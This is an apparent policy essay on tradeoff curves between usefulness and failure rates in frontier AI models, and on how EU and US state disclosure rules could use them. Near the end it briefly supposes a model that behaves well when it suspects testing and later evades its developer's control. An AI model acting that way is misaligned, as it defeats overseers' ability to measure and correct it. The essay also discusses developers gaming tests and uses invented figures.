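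Finally, the developer should explain the choice of weight. Here, raising the weight from 3 to 10 reduced usefulness by 2.6 points and prevented about 91 failures per million requests. Raising it to 100 would have reduced usefulness by another 9.7 points and prevented perhaps 7 more failures per million, though that improvement is uncertain because the counts were only 9 and 2. Someone who thinks each failure could be catastrophic might still prefer a weight of 100, and could use the table's figures to argue for it.

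The reasons are more convincing if the developer set its limit before seeing the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a team that defines its target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch and then checks the system against them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. If the developer in the earlier example had announced a limit of 20 failures per million in advance, it could justify releasing the model with a weight of 10 as the most useful one that met the limit.

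## How regulators could use frontier disclosures

Several governments now require developers of advanced AI to report how dangerous their models are. A developer can comply fully without revealing how much safer its model could have been, or how much less useful the extra safety would have made it.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are binding. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting a year later for new models and two years later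 for existing ones.

A developer that signs the Code estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. It can give numbers, but it can also write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", which are too vague to plot. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and releases the model only if the risks meet those criteria. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The reporting rules, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, require the report to include the relevant test results and a detailed justification for the release.

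California's SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They choose their own thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

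New York copied most of this in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), also requires developers to provide their summaries in machine-readable form and hire an independent auditor every year.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What large developers report about a new model | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
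| EU Code | voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | a full report to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | in force since January 1, 2026 | public summaries of risk assessments and results | none required, but the report must describe any outsiders' role |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect January 1, 2027 | same as California | same as California |
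| Illinois SB 315 | takes effect January 1, 2027 | same, in machine-readable form | annual audit from 2028 |
| California ASSURE Act | bill introduced December 7, 2026 | risk assessments before internal use and before release | evaluators assigned by the state |

The dates for the three state laws come from UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the New York State Senate's online code and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Requirements for outside checks have been the hardest part of such laws to pass. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York removed a similar requirement after heavy industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'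 *Show Your Work* (2026).

The ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53, would require developers to report loss-of-control incidents within 24 hours and would let the state issue emergency orders. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that the public knows about recent incidents of this kind mostly because companies chose to report them.

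Neither the enacted laws nor the Code requires developers to report more than one operating point, and Bauer-Kahan's summary of the new bill doesn't list this among its main requirements. The Code comes closest, because developers must compare each risk with safety measures in place against the risk from the "fully elicited" model, after testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. This gives two levels of risk but no usefulness score for either, so the AI Office can't tell how much the safety measures reduce usefulness. One recital in the Code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, but the reporting rules don't require them to measure the loss.

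### Was a better model available?

A regulator could use a curve to check whether the developer already had a model that dominated the one it released. The regulator could do this without deciding how much usefulness an avoided failure is worth.

The invented developer in the previous section released a model with a usefulness of 83.9 and 9 confirmed failures in a million answers. If it also had a checkpoint with a usefulness of 84.5 and 4 failures, the regulator could ask why the developer didn't release that one. There may be a good reason, such as slower answers or a weakness in cybersecurity that neither axis measures.

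The checkpoint's lower failure count may also be due to chance. If both models were equally safe, the checkpoint would produce 4 or fewer of the 13 failures about 13% of the time. Distinguishing true failure rates of 9 and 4 per million would take about four million answers from each model. Under a sensible rule, regulators would therefore demand an explanation only when the gap is larger than the measurement error.

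A developer with only one model would always pass, so the check could discourage developers from training or testing alternatives. To avoid this, a regulator would have to require a minimum number of settings.

### The price of a tenfold cut

A curve also shows roughly how much usefulness a developer would lose by making failures ten times rarer. In the same example, usefulness fell by about 2.5 points per tenfold cut as failures dropped from 100 per million to 9, and by about 15 points per tenfold cut as they dropped from 9 to 2.

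The second tradeoff could be anywhere between 6 and 89 points, because the strictest model failed only twice. A regulator would need a much larger test of that model before relying on this figure.

British safety law already uses this kind of comparison. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators describe the duty as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution under the 1974 act, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

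A curve would supply the figures for such an argument. Over a billion requests, reducing failures from 100 per million to 9 prevents about 91,000 failures, or 35,000 for each point of usefulness lost. Reducing them from 9 per million to 2 prevents about 7,000 more, or 720 for each point. A developer that stopped at 100 per million would struggle to show that going further was grossly disproportionate, while one that stopped at 9 would have a better case unless the failures were catastrophic.

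The comparison with workplaces is imperfect because workplace precautions mainly cost the employer money, while a stricter model gives users worse answers. Some users may need medical or security information that the model now withholds, and a regulator would have to count that loss as a harm too.

### Setting a limit

Some advocates want governments to do more than collect reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". A legal limit on failures is one possible next step, and tradeoff curves would let a regulator see how much usefulness a limit would sacrifice before choosing it. This invented example gives the highest usefulness each of three developers has reached within each limit.

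| Limit on failures per million | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 84 | 81 |
| 10 | 84 | 82 | 74 |
| 1 | 81 | 70 | no model meets it |

Tightening the limit from 100 to 10 lowers A and B by 2 points each and C by 7. Tightening it again to 1 lowers A by only 3 more points, but it lowers B by 12 more and could force C out of the market. A regulator who saw only the three released models would have to guess at these effects.

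The table doesn't determine which limit is best. A's results show that one failure per million is achievable in a useful model, which is a good argument for the strictest limit. But that limit could leave customers with one supplier, and C might have met it with another year of work. Regulators could phase the limit in and ask for new curves before each step.

Curves would also help the AI Office judge the safety margins that the Code requires. If the limit is 10 failures per million and a developer aims for a third of that, the margin lowers A's usefulness by about 1.4 points and B's by about 5.7, assuming that usefulness falls steadily with each tenfold cut in the failure rate. B has a much stronger incentive to keep its margin thin, so the AI Office should examine B's margin more closely.

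### Comparing developers

Two developers' curves are comparable only if both use the same requests and judge. Retesting every point on every curve would be expensive, but an independent tester could retest two points from each developer on a common test. If a developer reported 10 and 100 failures per million and the tester found 25 and 240, the developer's whole curve is probably too low by a factor of about 2.5. If the tester found 25 and 110, no single correction would fit, and the other points would need retesting.

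A common format would make this easier. The Illinois bill requires machine-readable summaries to help outsiders verify developers' claims, and a table of operating points would suit that purpose.

### The argument for a legal duty

The argument for making disclosure compulsory rests on five premises:

1. The choice of operating point affects people who have no say in it.
2. Outsiders can't judge that choice from a single pair of numbers.
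3. Developers have the missing information or can produce it at a reasonable cost.
4. Many developers won't publish it voluntarily.
5. Disclosure would do more good than harm.

A model's failures can hurt people who never used it. Seeing the alternatives would help regulators judge whether that risk is acceptable, because the answer depends partly on what else was possible. A failure probability of 1 in 100,000 may seem reasonable until regulators learn that the developer could have reached 1 in a million by giving up half a point of usefulness. Regulators could also judge a risk without asking whether it could have been lower, which is largely how the Code works.

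Developers seem unlikely to volunteer their curves. A company that publishes its curve gives critics evidence that it chose not to release a safer model, while rivals that publish only one pair of numbers avoid that criticism. California's legislature found in SB 53 that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Tradeoff curves would fit it well because they are evidence about choices companies have already made. The remaining premises, about cost and side effects, face more serious objections.

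### Weak curves and gamed tests

A developer could make its released model look good by putting little effort into the alternatives. Suppose developer A releases a model with a usefulness of 84 and 10 failures per million. Careful training at a stricter setting would reach 81 with 1 failure per million, but A trains that model carelessly and gets 60. On A's curve, cutting failures tenfold then appears to lower usefulness by 24 points, when careful training would lower it by only 3.

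Every number on that curve would be accurate. All three state laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor would have to show that the bad training run was not an honest mistake.

Regulators could also require developers to put similar effort into every setting and let an auditor inspect the training records. They could compare developers' tradeoff curves and ask for an explanation when one is unusually steep. As in British safety law, they could make the developer prove that greater safety was not reasonably practicable. These measures would make cheating harder, but would be weakest against a developer far ahead of its rivals, because nobody else could show what its model can do.

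Developers might also train for the test. Once a limit depends on a known set of prompts, a model can improve on those prompts without becoming safer in use. The usual defence is to draw new prompts after the developer has finalised the model, and keep them secret until after the test.

Monitoring after release provides a second check. A model with a measured rate of 10 failures per million should produce about 10,000 failures in a billion requests, so if monitoring confirms 50,000, either something was wrong with the test or the requests have changed. The Code already requires monitoring after release, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to check a judge, because a judge that is wrong on 10% of answers would show no errors in five samples 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so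 when checking a curve.

Developers can also game single published numbers, so the risk of gaming doesn't favor publishing one point over a curve. But it is a reason against attaching large penalties or rewards to any fixed public test.

### Secrets and weak spots

The average scores on a curve reveal little about how a developer trained its models, but more detailed results are riskier to publish. Failure rates broken down by type of weapon or attack could show criminals which requests to try, and rivals could learn something from a full list of settings and scores.

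The models themselves may pose a larger danger. To measure the risky end of the curve, a developer has to train or keep models with weaker safeguards, which someone could steal. Developers often have such models anyway. The Code requires them to give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. But a disclosure rule shouldn't require a developer to create a dangerous model just to complete a chart, so it could require measurements only at the released setting and stricter ones.

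Confidential filing addresses much of the rest. Under the Code, the AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions, while the public summary can omit sensitive details. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets and security information, but developers must keep the full version for five years and, where they safely can, describe and justify the redactions. The Illinois auditor sees the unredacted documents. A regulator could therefore receive failure rates by category while the public sees only the overall curve.

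The drawback of confidential filings is that outside researchers can't criticise them and customers can't use them to choose between models. The regulator would also need staff able to interpret the filings. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to recruit more technical experts.

### Cost

A five-point curve that can support a limit of one in a million requires at least 15 million judged answers. If producing and judging each answer costs one cent, the test costs $150,000. If each answer is a long agent task that costs a dollar, the test costs $15 million, or 3% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer under the state laws. That would be a heavy burden for a company near the threshold but a minor one for the largest.

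Measuring a frontier adds extra training, though a developer can reduce the amount by using saved checkpoints or blended models. Three well-measured points would also be more useful to a regulator than ten poorly measured ones. Few companies would have to comply, since the chairs drafted the Code's safety chapter on the assumption that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers.

Developers may care more about delay than cost. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Testing several models in parallel doesn't have to take much longer than testing one, but training new ones at the last minute would add time. A rule could avoid most of this delay by accepting alternatives trained from a slightly earlier version of the network, although their scores might differ from what the final version would achieve.

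### Risks that nobody can count

A chart of yearly catastrophe risk would be mostly guesswork, because the laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, while tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Converting one into the other requires numbers that nobody has, such as how often a harmful answer leads to an attack. Suppose a model receives 100 billion requests a year and gives someone serious help with a weapon once in a billion requests, or 100 times a year. If one such answer in 10,000 leads to an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 1% a year. If one in 100 does, the chance is 63%, and if one in a million does, it is 0.01%.

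Regulators can still compare settings despite this uncertainty. If the failure rate falls to a tenth and nothing else changes, the expected number of attacks falls to a tenth, whichever conversion rate is right. A regulator can therefore use the curve to judge whether a safer setting's relative reduction in risk was worth the loss of helpfulness, without knowing the absolute risk.

The failure rate per answer is a poor measure of risk when attackers keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. At 0.1%, they still succeed 63% of the time, so a tenfold cut in failures per answer reduces the attacker's success by little more than a third. For determined attackers, the frontier's failure axis should show the chance of success within a stated number of attempts or hours of work.

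Some risks have no reliable measure to plot on a frontier curve. A model that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested might have a very low measured failure rate and still evade its developer's control later. A curve could then do harm by making an unmeasured risk look small.

Safety cases are better suited to such risks. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. Similarly, the Code requires the Model Report to explain why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A developer could include expert judgement, security measures and studies of the model's internal workings, which can't be plotted on a chart.

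A sound safety case can still leave out a better option. For example, it might show that 9 failures per million is acceptable but omit an equally useful model with only 4. For risks that tests can measure, a regulator could require the developer to include the tradeoff curve in the safety case and to list separately the risks that the curve doesn't cover.

### A limited duty to disclose

The objections are strongest against a rule that makes every developer publish a complete curve. A narrower rule would avoid many of them. Developers would confidentially file results for the released model, at least two stricter settings, and any tested model that appears to dominate the released one. An independent tester would retest the released model and one alternative chosen by the regulator. The public would see the overall figures with their intervals.

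Current arrangements for outside testing wouldn't fully support this. Under the Code, a developer can go without independent evaluators if an early search finds no qualified ones, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complied with the law's framework and reporting rules, not how often the model fails. State-assigned evaluators under the ASSURE Act might be able to examine unreleased checkpoints, depending on what access the final law gives them.

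New York may offer the shortest route to such a rule. Its Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations under the RAISE Act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, such as every two years, and the Commission could use a review to add alternative settings to the Model Report. California's developers must explain how their frameworks incorporate recognised standards and industry practices, so a technical standard for curves could influence their reports without a new law. The federal government could still resist any state rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states are converging on published safety frameworks, but that the federal government has opposed their attempts to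 regulate advanced AI.
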